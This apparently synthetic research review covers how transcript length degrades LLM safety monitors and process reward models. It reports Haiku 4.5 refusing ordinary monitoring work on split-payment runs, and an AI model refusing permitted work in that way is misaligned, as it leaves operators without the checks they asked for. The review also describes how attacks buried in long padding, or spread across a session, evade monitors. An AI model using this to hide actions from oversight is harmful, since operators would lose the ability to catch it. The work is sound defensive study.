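Du and colleagues also reduced this loss by having Mistral first recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the recitation, without the long input. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised its math accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The method depends on identifying the relevant facts, which a monitor often can't do.

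### Results from 2026

Recent models can read much longer inputs, and the size of the loss now varies widely between them. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to one million tokens and compared each model's average score up to 128,000 tokens with its average over the whole range. The score fell by 24.3% on average, but by only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and by 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Because the scores are averaged over many lengths, these drops probably understate the loss at one million tokens. However, Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any input that exceeded a model's window, so part of some drops comes from text that the model never received.

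Losses also vary between tasks. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3 between the two ranges, while its score for learning from examples in the input was still 98.0 over the full range. Coding tasks held up better than retrieval for many models. Shorter inputs can cause losses too. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a median loss of 10.4 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens across 26 models, although one model showed none. Part of this loss came from invented answers about things the documents never mentioned. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of such answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. A monitor with the same fault would raise more false alarms on long transcripts.

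The clearest improvement is on GraphWalks, a test in which the model reads a long list of links and finds all the points a given number of links away from a starting point. On inputs between 256,000 and one million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.7% and the newer Claude Mythos Preview 80.0%, according to jc-aiwiki's *claude mythos preview*. Scores still fell as inputs got longer, with Agentpedia reporting that Claude Mythos 5's F1 dropped from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at one million, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 85.9 to 68.1. The longer inputs also contain larger networks, which makes the problems themselves harder.

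Tran and Saparov varied input length and difficulty separately. Their inputs describe scientific papers and their reference lists, and most questions ask whether a chain of citations connects one paper to another. As inputs grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but each setting had at most 100 questions, so the 11-point drop could easily be real. The length of the citation chain had a larger effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83–87% with chains of up to 16 papers and 59% with chains of 32, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75% with 8 papers to 54% with 32.

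Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, found an even sharper contrast between kinds of task. At 512,000 tokens, five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, recalled facts almost perfectly but often did no better than naive guessing on three tasks that required them to track changes. In one of these, the input lists swaps of cups on 100 tables, and the model has to say where the balls on one table end up. A person could do this with pen and paper, but one missed swap can make the answer wrong. Longer inputs contain more swaps, so this result combines the effects of length and difficulty. The researchers also told the models not to solve these tasks with code, though a monitor in practice might be allowed to.

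*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested four open-weight models as agents on difficult search questions, where the agents build up their own long inputs. As the runs grew longer, the agents increasingly gave up or gave wrong answers that they had marked as uncertain, long before their context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens were full. GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its runs on one benchmark in one of these two ways, and prompting it to continue lowered the figure only to 57.8%.

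Hard questions also produce long runs, so this pattern alone doesn't show that length causes the failures. Xia and colleagues found them common even among failed runs on questions that the model usually solved. They also shortened the context by having Qwen3.5 delegate parts of a search to sub-agents that returned only summaries. Its accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 35.0% to 54.0%, and the share of runs ending in these failures fell from 53.4% to 6.4%. Some of the gain must come from extra searching, because tool calls per run more than doubled. With delegation, nearly a third of the runs ended without an answer.

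### What carries over to monitoring

In a retrieval test, the question tells the model what to look for. A monitor gets at most a general description of harmful behavior and must notice which of several hundred steps fits it. A command that copies a password file into a public folder might not contain the word "leak" or anything like it. Such a step resembles the sentences in Chroma's tests that only loosely matched the question, where models' accuracy fell fastest as inputs grew. A blatantly harmful step may be easier to find because it stands out from the routine work around it. Models found off-topic sentences more easily in one of Chroma's two sets of filler text, but in the other the topic made little difference.

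The evidence may also be spread over distant steps. Suppose a user mentions at step 3 that a certain folder holds the only copy of the data. At step 110 the agent stores that folder's name in a variable, and at step 240 it deletes whatever the variable points to. A monitor that can retrieve each of these lines when asked could still miss that the agent deleted the only copy, because it has to connect the lines without being asked. Yen and colleagues show that a model can have nearly perfect recall and still fail to keep track of changes, so a good retrieval score doesn't show that a monitor would catch the deletion. Some faults, such as a backup the agent never made, leave no line to retrieve. Chroma cites AbsenceBench, which tests whether models notice missing text, as another test on which models get worse as inputs get longer.

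A monitor also always has the option of answering that nothing is wrong, and Tran and Saparov tested the effect of such an option. They gave models multiple-choice questions in which exactly one of the listed papers was connected to the starting paper. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 68% correctly and Qwen3.5-35B 72%. The researchers then added the option that none of the papers was connected, which was never true. These two models chose it about 85% of the time, after writing roughly half as much reasoning as before, and their accuracy fell to 14% and 15%. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. A weaker monitor may therefore pick the dangerous step from a short list but answer that there is none when asked whether the run contains one.

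## Monitors that read whole agent transcripts

AI companies use language models to check what their internal agents do. A monitor reads the transcript of each finished session, and human reviewers look at the sessions it flags. In *Classifier context rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) studied how these monitors' verdicts change with transcript length. They did the work in an Anthropic fellowship program, and their prompt resembles the one Anthropic uses for such checks.

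### More misses after harmless padding

Martin and Roger built long transcripts in two ways. For one test, they took a clean Claude Code transcript and attached a malicious command to one of the agent's tool calls. The command was a blatant attack that either sent the user's data to an outside server or ran untrusted code. For the other test, they joined clean Claude Code transcripts to MonitorBench transcripts in which an agent carries out a subtler attack by disabling a firewall.

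The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at several levels of reasoning effort. They missed the attacks in the MonitorBench transcripts 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. All three also had much more trouble catching the blatant attacks in long transcripts than in short ones, and none caught all of them in the long transcripts.

The range from twofold to 30-fold partly reflects how well the monitors did on the short transcripts. No monitor can miss more than 100% of attacks, so a miss rate can rise 30-fold only if it starts at 3.3% or lower. A monitor that goes from missing 2% of attacks to missing 60% has a 30-fold increase, and one that goes from 30% to 60% has a twofold increase, but both are equally unreliable on the long transcripts.

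The attacks and instructions stayed the same as the transcripts grew, so neither harder attacks nor inherited mistakes can explain the decline. This makes the study much stronger evidence about the effect of length than a comparison of naturally short and long runs would be. Its main limitation is that the padding came from one researcher's coding sessions, and transcripts of other kinds of agent work may be easier or harder to search.

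### Lost discrimination or a more reluctant monitor

Martin and Roger tuned each model's prompt only to keep false positives below 2% and did not measure the exact rate, so they warn that comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons of the same model across transcript lengths. It is also unclear whether the monitors became worse at telling attacks from normal work or only more reluctant to answer "true".

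An invented example shows how much these two explanations differ. Suppose a monitor gives each transcript an internal suspicion score and answers "true" when the score is above a fixed cut-off. The scores of clean and malicious transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width. On short transcripts, the monitor catches 97% of attacks and flags 2% of clean transcripts, so the centers of the curves are 3.9 standard deviations apart. On long transcripts, it catches only 40% of attacks.

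Both of the following cases satisfy the condition "below 2%". If the curves are still 3.9 standard deviations apart, the monitor now flags only about 1 in 70,000 clean transcripts, and lowering the cut-off would restore 97% recall with 2% false positives. If the monitor still flags 2% of clean transcripts, the curves are only 1.8 standard deviations apart, and catching 97% of attacks would mean flagging about half of all clean transcripts.

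A test on a few hundred long, clean transcripts could distinguish between these two extremes. In 300 such transcripts, a 2% rate would produce about six false alarms, and a rate of 1 in 70,000 would almost certainly produce none. If an operator keeps the same prompt, the monitor will miss the same attacks whichever rate is correct.

### The weak middle and the effect of reasoning

Martin and Roger also moved the inserted command to different places in the transcript. The monitors had the most trouble detecting it in the middle, especially without extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before it replies). Chroma found no notable effect of position in its main retrieval task, so the old "lost in the middle" pattern seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

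The worst result comes from MonitorBench transcripts with padding on both sides. With 500,000 tokens before the transcript and 100,000 after it, Opus 4.6 without extended thinking caught just 5% of the attacks. With extended thinking, its detection rate fell far less. The required reply format may explain part of this difference, because without extended thinking the model must answer "true" or "false" before writing any analysis.

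More reasoning usually improved recall. But Opus 4.6 did not use a larger reasoning budget, and GPT-5.4 did not benefit from one on the MonitorBench transcripts that began with padding.

The misses in the two tests also seem to have different causes. Models could recognize the blatant commands when the transcript ended right after them, so those misses were largely due to the text that followed. In the MonitorBench test, recall fell even when all the padding came before the attack. A prefix monitor, which never sees later text, should therefore do fairly well on blatant actions deep in a run but may still miss subtle ones.

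### Repeated checks, reminders and fine-tuning

The finding about later text suggests running the monitor several times during a session, so that it judges each action while that action is near the end of its input. Martin and Roger cut the transcript after each action and gave the monitor everything up to that point. They also tried checking only some of these prefixes, since checking all of them is expensive. More frequent checks caught more attacks, although each extra check could also raise a false alarm.

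A method that uses less compute is to leave the transcript whole and insert a reminder after every tool call to look for malicious actions. Martin and Roger also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on inputs of 65,000 tokens, using two kinds of data. The first was real transcripts with artificial one-line attacks. The second was computer-generated logs, such as a company's spending approvals, with a policy on who needed approval for which transactions. The model had to find violations of the policy, a task that resembles monitoring but needs no examples of attacks.

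| Remedy | Blatant inserted commands | MonitorBench attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder after every tool call | Caught more | No help with 300,000 tokens of padding on each side |
| Training on one-line attacks | Large improvement | No statistically significant improvement with padding in front |
| Training on approval logs | Small improvement | Worse with padding in front |

All three remedies helped with the blatant commands but not with the subtler attack. The large improvement came from training examples that closely resembled the test, and Martin and Roger suspect that the model simply became more alert to out-of-place commands. Making the logs more varied did not help. They still think the improvement suggests that current models could do better at this task than they do by default, but they consider neither dataset good enough for training a real monitor.

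Every attack in this study takes up only a short stretch of the transcript. Martin and Roger expect monitors to have even more trouble with an attack whose parts are spread across the whole session.

### Rising suspicion of harmless runs

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) included one attack of this spread-out kind and found a different problem. The monitors gave harmless runs high suspicion scores. The runs come from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which agents may pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. Here the ordinary work is to read a user's emails, find out how much she owes her friends and pay them. The monitor sees the agent's tool calls and their results but not its private reasoning, and rates how suspicious the run is from 1 to 5.

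Yang and colleagues planted four kinds of violation:

- The agent pays an address that differs slightly from the one the user gave.
- The user asks the agent to pay whoever holds a certain role, and the agent pays someone else.
- The agent splits a prohibited payment into several smaller ones.
- The agent uses money from a budget that the user's instructions exclude.

Normal runs of this task take about 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. The researchers reordered tool calls where the task's logic allowed it and added blocks of email and file searches. This gave them six length groups, from under 10,000 to over 50,000 tokens. They placed violations at the beginning, middle or end, with 20 trajectories for each combination of length and position. Each run with a violation has a harmless version that is otherwise identical.

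Their main measure is the suspicion gap:

Δ = (mean score of bad runs) − (mean score of harmless runs)

On a scale from 1 to 5, the gap can be at most 4. A gap of 0 means that the monitor gives bad runs and their harmless counterparts the same average score. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank as the runs got longer and was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. In runs above 30,000 tokens, Yang and colleagues found higher scores for harmless runs than for bad ones, which they call paranoia.

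A gap near zero doesn't prove that a monitor scores harmless runs too high, because the gap is the same whether it gives every run a 1 or a 5. The gap can also miss a rise in false alarms. If the mean score rises from 1.5 to 3 for harmless runs and from 3 to 4.5 for bad runs, the gap stays at 1.5, but an operator who reviews every run scoring 3 or more will now review a typical harmless run. Yang and colleagues prefer the gap to AUROC because they consider it more sensitive to changes in calibration, but raising every score by the same amount changes neither. Evaluations therefore need to report both means at each transcript length.

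### A change in content at 30,000 tokens

The long runs in this study also differ from the short ones in content. The table shows the share of tokens from added events, along with the result for Sonnet 4.5.

| Violation | Under 10K | 20K–30K | 30K–40K | Over 50K | Suspicion gap of Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered address | 15.2% | 10.1% | 47.2% | 57.5% | Collapses in long runs |
| Wrong person for a role | 12.2% | 2.4% | 46.9% | 53.0% | Low at every length |
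| Split payment | 10.2% | 8.3% | 8.8% | 6.1% | Collapses in long runs |
| Excluded budget | 12.7% | 36.4% | 48.1% | 53.1% | Low at every length |

For two of the four violations, the share of added material jumps to almost half at about 30,000 tokens, where the paper reports that paranoia sets in. The agent's mix of tools also changes abruptly there. A monitor that reacted to an unusual amount of searching, and not to length, could produce the same result. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that the additions had not changed which runs were safe or made the violations impossible to find, but this doesn't rule out the change in tool use as an explanation.

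The violations involving roles and budgets are weak evidence about the effect of length, because the monitor separated those runs poorly even when they were short. The split payments are better evidence than the altered addresses that length itself lowers the monitor's accuracy, because the added share stays between 6% and 10% throughout for split payments, while the content changes sharply for altered addresses.

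Some models refused to judge these runs, which complicates even that evidence. Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, apparently took the request as asking for help with money laundering. It refused every split-payment run up to 40,000 tokens, 80% of those between 40,000 and 50,000, and 86.7% of the longest. Yang and colleagues suggest that overloaded models default to high suspicion or refusal. That doesn't fit Haiku 4.5, which refused most often on the shortest runs.

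### A ledger between the transcript and the judge

The proposed remedy splits the monitor's work into two stages. In the first, a model reads the full transcript in the role of a neutral log parser and writes a ledger, a structured list of the facts relevant to one kind of violation. For the altered address, these might be the address the user gave and the address the agent paid. In the second stage, another model call receives only the ledger, so it doesn't have to find the evidence among 50,000 tokens of searches. It compares the ledger with the safety rules and gives a score from 1 to 5.

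With the ledger, Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap stayed above 1.5 for most of the violations, even in the longest runs. All seven Claude models in the study, from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations, got better at detecting the use of an excluded budget in those runs. The weakest, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex violations.

The judge still sometimes gave low scores to runs with split payments. The first stage's neutral wording prevented the refusals, but it sometimes also hid what was wrong, because a ledger that lists three modest transfers may look like ordinary bookkeeping. A first-stage prompt with more emphasis on wrongdoing might fix this, but it could also bring back the refusals.

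It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from splitting the work. Each kind of violation had its own first-stage prompt specifying what information to extract, while the ordinary monitor had one general prompt. That prompt includes the line "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious," but it also instructs the monitor to check that the agent followed instructions, so it's unclear how the monitor should treat something like an excluded budget. This could be why the ordinary monitor did poorly on that violation at every length. A fairer comparison would have given the ordinary monitor the same list of things to check.

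An experiment in *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows how much such a list can matter. Seven models had to notice when an online service had given a customer the wrong type of information, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. Their mean balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of good cases left unflagged) rose from 58.9% to 83.8% after Xu added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind. The transcripts were short, and the models still read them in one pass.

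Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested a similar two-stage monitor that is not told in advance which kind of violation to expect. An extractor reads the whole transcript and picks out suspicious steps, and an evaluator scores the run from those steps alone. This shortens the evaluator's input, but that doesn't help if the extractor misses the relevant step. They ran the monitor with six inexpensive models on 1,037 attacks that other researchers had refined to be hard to detect. They had Claude Opus 5 sort 1,200 of the failures by type, and in 621 the monitor had not noticed the attack at all.

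The same researchers added hints from conventional software to the transcript. One program linked steps that touched the same files, another scanned for known dangerous patterns, and a third compared the agent's actions with a list of what the task allowed, which a language model wrote from the task description. The hints corrected 149 of the 621 complete misses and about a quarter of the failures overall. When the monitors were set to flag 5% of harmless runs, the hints also raised recall for five of the six models, but the best monitor, Qwen3.6-Flash, still caught only 51.8% of the attacks.

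With the hints in place, upgrading the evaluator improved the results more than upgrading the extractor. Upgrading only the evaluator from GPT-4.1-mini to Qwen3.6-Flash gave 84% of the improvement from upgrading both stages, while upgrading only the extractor gave 21%. This should help keep down the cost of a two-stage monitor, because the extractor, which reads the long transcript, benefits less from a stronger model. The result may depend on the hints, though, since they made the extractor's task easier.

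For attacks spread over time, tracking links between an agent's actions may work better than giving the monitor more raw history. Xu cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent hid a side task across several batches of code changes. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between the batches reduced the share of gradual attacks that evaded detection, from 93% to 47%. Monitors that only saw more of the history did considerably worse.

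### A length sweep in which two monitors collapsed

Xu also varied session length while keeping the monitor's task the same. A customer of a shared online service asks for a piece of personal information, and the monitor has to decide whether the answer came from another customer's data. If the service replies with a plausible delivery address, the transcript alone may not show whose address it is.

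This sets a limit that no monitor can exceed. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of transcripts from clean sessions and P₁ that of transcripts from sessions with a leak. A monitor that flags some set of transcripts has a balanced accuracy of

BA = ½ + ½ [P₁(flagged) − P₀(flagged)].

The difference in brackets is at most the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of transcripts. This distance is 1 if the two kinds of session never produce the same transcript. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, in which case every monitor has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Xu made the distributions identical by drawing two equally plausible values and flipping a coin to decide which one belonged to the customer.

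A monitor can do better if it sees two runs of the same request, with the other customers' background data changed between runs. Xu gave the monitors both runs and told them to block the answer if the stated value differed. The seven models averaged 90.0% on sessions with a single exchange and 86.3% on agent sessions with 16 turns of tool calls and results.

The sweep went from 2 to 64 turns, with the value always stated at the midpoint. Monitors that saw a single run stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% accuracy at every length, as the limit requires. This stability is not evidence of robustness, because their accuracy was already as low as guessing. Nor is it evidence of robustness that Sonnet 4.5 judged some violations in the bank-transfer test poorly at every length.

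For monitors given both runs and the rule, the average declined smoothly as sessions got longer, but no individual model followed the average. Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points, while the other five stayed level or improved by up to 9. Xu describes the two as going from near-perfect to barely better than chance, although a monitor that starts near 100% and loses 39 points still scores about 60%. Even if both lost 39 points and the other five didn't change, the average of the seven would fall by only about 11 points. An operator who saw only the average would therefore expect a mild decline from any of the models. The short-session scores didn't indicate which two would drop sharply.

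This test isolates length better than the bank-transfer runs do, because the surrounding turns were drawn independently of whether there was a leak. But the task is narrower than real monitoring, since the monitor is looking for a known value and only has to compare two instances of it. In the longest sessions, those instances are about 64 turns apart if one run follows the other. Accuracy may decline differently when the monitor has to search for an unknown danger.

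The models in the sweep, which include GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4, are fairly old. Xu also limited verdict-only replies to 40 tokens, which left no room to write out the comparison. The two models that collapsed might have done better with room to reason, since extended thinking prevented much of Opus 4.6's loss in Martin and Roger's tests.

### Why length leads to misses in one test and suspicion in another

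Martin and Roger's monitors increasingly let attacks pass, while Yang and colleagues found that some monitors began to treat harmless work as suspicious. These results could both be explained if a monitor that loses track of the evidence falls back on a default answer, and that default differs between monitors. Xu observed such defaults in monitors that had no useful evidence. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions. When the monitors had the option to answer that they couldn't verify the session, which was the correct answer, they chose it only 12.6% of the time.

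The prompt probably also affects the default. Martin and Roger tuned their prompts to keep false alarms rare, which favors "false" in uncertain cases. In the bank-transfer study, the general prompt said that users were relying on the monitor to catch attempts to harm them, and nothing in the setup kept the scores of harmless runs low. The studies also used different models and transcripts of very different lengths, so the prompt's role is still a guess. Running one model with both prompts on the same long transcripts would test it.

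In practice, a monitor's rising suspicion can also lead to missed attacks. Suppose a company has 10,000 harmless sessions a week. At a false-positive rate of 2%, its reviewers receive 200 false alarms, and at 20% they receive 2,000. If they can only handle a few hundred, the company has to raise the threshold or leave some alarms unread, and either choice lets real attacks through. Llama-3.1-8B and Sonnet 4 both scored about 50% on balanced accuracy with opposite errors, so that figure alone doesn't show whether a monitor tends to miss attacks or raise false alarms.

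The evidence that misses increase with length is the strongest of the three findings, because Martin and Roger held the attack constant and used three leading models of early 2026. The evidence that length causes false suspicion is weaker, because the content also changed at 30,000 tokens. The sweep gives good reason to test each model separately. General capability may be a poor guide to which monitors need the most attention. Across nine models, Xu found no clear relationship between capability and how much usable evidence a monitor wasted in short sessions, although a sample of nine would reveal only a strong relationship.

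No one appears to have published a repeat of any of these length tests on models from late 2026. Ben-Levi and colleagues cited Martin and Roger's result in October but did not vary the length of their own transcripts. Newer models do much better than Opus 4.6 on the longest GraphWalks problems, so the increase in misses may be smaller now. Confirming that would require rerunning the monitoring tests.

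## Process reward models on long chains of reasoning

The monitors in these tests were general-purpose language models following a prompt. Process reward models (PRMs) instead learn to judge steps from labeled examples. Since a PRM is a prefix monitor, text after a step can't affect its judgment of that step. Its accuracy on late steps should depend on how many such steps its training data contained and how accurately they were labeled.

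### How a PRM learns

The labels come either from people or from a model's attempts to finish the solution. PRM800K, the best-known human-labeled set, contains about 800,000 step ratings that Lightman and colleagues collected for solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems. Annotators rated each step as correct, neutral or incorrect. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) estimate that human labels cost about 50 cents a step, or about $300,000 for the 594,690 steps they use.

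The cheaper method labels a step by sampling continuations from it. For step 5, a program gives a language model the question and the first five steps, has it finish the solution several times, and compares the final answers with the known one. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step is labeled 0.75, or "correct" under a rule that requires only one success. Math-Shepherd, one of the training sets in Zhu, Zheng and colleagues' *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), has 400,000 machine-made labels.

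In Zhu and colleagues' PRM, a language model reads the question and the steps so far and then predicts either "+" or "−". If ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are its raw scores for the two symbols, its estimate of the probability that everything up to step t is correct is

p(t) = exp(ℓ₊) / (exp(ℓ₊) + exp(ℓ₋)).

Developers typically train PRMs to minimize a cross-entropy loss, which adds up a penalty for each of the T steps in a solution:

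L = − Σ [ y(t) log p(t) + (1 − y(t)) log(1 − p(t)) ], for t = 1 to T.

Here y(t) is 1 if the label is "correct" and 0 if it is "wrong". (Jia and colleagues use the opposite coding.) If a PRM gives a step a 90% chance of being correct, the penalty is 0.11 when the label is "correct" and 2.30 when it is "wrong".

This loss can make scores depend on position. The average loss is lowest when p(t) equals the share of correct labels among steps that the PRM can't distinguish, and the PRM can distinguish steps by their position. Suppose that 95% of second steps and 60% of ninth steps in the training data are correct, and that the PRM scores a step whose wording is three times as common in wrong steps as in correct ones. The best estimate of the probability that the step is correct is then 86% at step 2 and 33% at step 9, so a threshold of 50% flags only the later step. This is appropriate if the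 monitored runs have the same mix of correct and wrong steps at each depth as the training data. If they don't, the PRM will raise too many alarms at some depths and too few at others.

### Short training solutions and unfamiliar steps

The filtered PRM800K data in LUCID contains 90,340 solutions, averaging 6.6 steps each. If a solution were equally likely to end at each step it reached, about 4% of them would reach step 20 and 0.16% would reach step 40, leaving fewer than 150 examples of a fortieth step and almost none of a ninetieth. Math-Shepherd draws on GSM8K and MATH, whose solutions are also short.

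Late steps in a long chain also tend to serve different purposes from early ones. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built DeltaBench, a test set of chains from reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. These chains mostly begin with an analysis of the problem. Checking and reflection take up more space as the chain goes on, and conclusions become more common toward the end. Annotators judged 27% of the sections redundant and about 68% of the reflections useless. Much of this material may be unlike the training data of a PRM trained on tidy seven-step solutions. But some of it appears early in the chain, so the PRM could do badly at every depth.

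Zhu and colleagues instead attribute unfamiliar steps to differences between the models that write the solutions. On the same puzzle, GPT-4o analyzes and calculates, Qwen-72B sets up equations, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5B tries out possibilities. A PRM trained only on one model's solutions may therefore misjudge another's, even as early as step 2.

Their remedy is to retrieve similar questions and similar steps from a database and show them to the PRM, both in training and in use. On ProcessBench, this raised the average F1, which combines accuracy on solutions with an error and on solutions without one, from 59.9 to 65.8. Similar questions alone gave 65.0 and similar steps alone 63.0, so unfamiliar steps seem to be only part of the problem. But when Murugaboopathy and colleagues tried retrieval with GPT-5-mini, which had not been trained to use the examples, accuracy fell from 76.6% to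 55.0%. The retrieved examples had replaced the earlier steps of the solution, and restoring those steps raised accuracy to 69.9%.

### Labels from continuations near the end

Labeling steps by sampled continuations favors late steps, because less of the problem remains to be solved. Suppose a model gets each remaining step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. Continuations from a correct step will succeed 36% of the time with 20 steps to go, and 90% of the time with two to go. If one success in four attempts earns the label "correct", the earlier step has a 17% chance of being mislabeled "wrong", and the later one about a 1 in 11,000 chance. With fractional labels, the two steps would average 0.36 and 0.90 even though both are correct, and a PRM could learn to give higher scores toward the end of a solution.

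This advantage applies only to correct steps. A wrong step gets a false "correct" label whenever the model fixes or ignores the error and still reaches the right answer. Jia and Mu's experiment in effect sampled one continuation after a corrupted step, and the model reached the right answer more often when that step came late. Labeling from a single continuation would therefore have mislabeled late errors more often than early ones, though the mix of tasks may explain the difference.

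Labels from continuations could thus be more reliable for late correct steps and less reliable for late wrong ones. A PRM trained on them would raise few false alarms near the end of a solution but miss more of the errors there. This is a prediction based on the labeling method, and testing it would require human labels for the same steps.

### PRMs and critics on chains of different lengths

DeltaBench (He et al.) provides the most direct evidence on trained PRMs and long chains. It has 1,236 chains on math, programming, science and general reasoning, with an average length of 4,418 tokens and a maximum of 13,246. GPT-4 grouped the steps of each chain into an average of 16 sections, and annotators with graduate degrees marked the sections that contained errors.

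The study compared six PRMs with critics, which are general language models prompted to list all the wrong sections after reading the whole chain. The critics' F1 was markedly lower on chains of 4,000–7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000–3,000 tokens. The PRMs' F1 was steadier, and He and colleagues attribute this to the PRMs scoring one section at a time instead of processing the whole chain at once. This explanation fits the padding experiments on agent transcripts, where text after a blatant attack caused many of the misses.

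However, the PRMs were also less accurate overall. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had an F1 of 29.2, compared with 40.8 for the best critic, GPT-4 Turbo. The 72B version of the same PRM scored 26.4, and the other four PRMs scored between 2.2 and 12.0. The PRMs' average was so low at every length that it could hardly fall much further, so the flat trend is only weak evidence of robustness.

Some of the PRMs' low F1 scores come from the threshold used to flag errors. He and colleagues flagged a section if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average for all sections. By this rule, a 1.5B-parameter PRM from Skywork had an F1 of 3.1. Yet the section it rated lowest was wrong in about 32% of chains, and for the best PRM this figure was 49%, so the section scores evidently contained information that was lost by applying the threshold.

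The critics' decline is also hard to attribute to length alone, because DeltaBench compares different chains, and the longer ones may come from harder problems or contain other kinds of errors. Critics were generally best at recognizing calculation errors and worst at recognizing strategy errors, so a larger share of strategy errors in longer chains could lower their scores. DeltaBench also groups chains by total length, so we can't tell from this comparison whether critics missed early or late errors.

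### Moving the error within a solution

In *MPBench*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied the position of the error. They used GPT-4o to insert errors into worked solutions to questions that combine text and images, and prompted 12 models to do two tasks. In path search, the model sees the question and the steps so far and chooses between a correct and a wrong next step. In single-step judging, it rates every step of a complete solution.

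Performance in path search generally fell as the error moved from step 2 to step 10. Performance in single-step judging depended less on the error's position and sometimes improved when the error came later. Xu and colleagues suggest that path search gets harder because errors accumulate or because the number of possible paths grows exponentially. The second explanation is unconvincing, since the model only chooses between two candidates.

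The tasks also differed in that the prompt for single-step judging included the later steps and the correct final answer, while path search provided neither. A wrong step near the end may plainly contradict that answer, which makes it easier to spot. A PRM scoring an unfinished chain lacks this information too, so path search, where performance got worse at later positions, is closer to what a PRM does. However, these were prompted models, not trained PRMs, and step 10 is not very deep. Errors were also most common at step 4, so the results for the latest positions are based on fewer cases.

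Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, varied response length and error position separately, but for reward models that judge a whole response. They generated responses to 100 instructions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then created pairs by inserting a false or harmful statement into one copy of a response and a true or harmless counterpart at the same place in the other. The reward model had to prefer the copy with the true or harmless statement. The total of 7,200 pairs is consistent with testing both kinds of error at one position for every 1,000 tokens of each response.

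Huang and colleagues tested two models. GPT-4o, which writes out its verdict, was fairly accurate at 1,000–2,000 tokens, got worse as responses grew longer, and was weakest when the error was in the middle. A Skywork classifier, which returns only a number, was less affected by length and was most accurate when the error came near the end. They suggest that it did better on late errors because the preference pairs used to train classifiers often differ mainly in their later parts. Another possible reason is that such classifiers usually compute their score at the last token, which is close to a late error.

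If the second explanation is right, it favors PRMs, because the step a PRM judges is always the most recent text. But the test included no reasoning tasks, because an inserted error would have broken the flow of the argument. A false statement in an essay is also easier to check on its own than step 60 of a proof, which may be wrong only because of something in step 12.

The same study offers some evidence on the conjecture that a shortage of long examples causes a decline. Huang and colleagues divided 30,000 training pairs into four groups by length and trained models on each. Classifiers did about equally well regardless of the group they were trained on, while generative models tended to do better after training on longer texts. A classifier may therefore cope with responses longer than those in its training data, but it is uncertain whether the same applies to a PRM that must judge hundreds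 of successive steps.

### A judge that gets stricter

LUCID reports the steepest decline in accuracy with step position. Murugaboopathy and colleagues used GPT-5-mini (listed in their settings as a March 2026 version of gpt-5.4-mini) as a prefix monitor to rate steps from PRM800K. They counted a rating as accurate if it matched the human label, and treated "neutral" steps as wrong.

The table divides the steps by relative position. The recall and false-positive rates are estimates calculated from the three columns before them. If c is the share of steps that are correct, r is the share rated correct, and s is the share that are both, then accuracy equals 2s + 1 − c − r. Solving for s gives both rates.

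| Part of the solution | Actually correct | Rated correct | Accuracy | Recall (estimated) | False-positive rate (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 89.7% | 92.4% | 84.2% | 10% | 7% |
| Second fifth | 92.3% | 88.3% | 83.0% | 16% | 11% |
| Third fifth | 92.3% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 24% | 17% |
| Fourth fifth | 91.2% | 74.1% | 71.0% | 32% | 25% |
| Last fifth | 92.1% | 59.9% | 58.8% | 43% | 40% |

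Accuracy fell by 25 points because the model flagged more and more steps, both wrong and correct. About nine in ten steps were correct, so the extra false alarms outnumbered the extra catches. The model did not become worse at catching errors, but in every fifth it flagged wrong steps at only a slightly higher rate than correct ones. The recall estimates are rough because wrong steps are scarce and the accuracies appear to come from a smaller sample than the other rates, but they agree with the 21.4% recall that the study reports for all positions combined.

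This is the same kind of change as the rising suspicion in the bank-transfer runs, but it happens within a few lines of math. Murugaboopathy and colleagues propose three explanations: the model's skepticism builds up over the chain, the model doesn't separate whether a step is sound from how close it is to the final answer, and later steps are longer and more complex.

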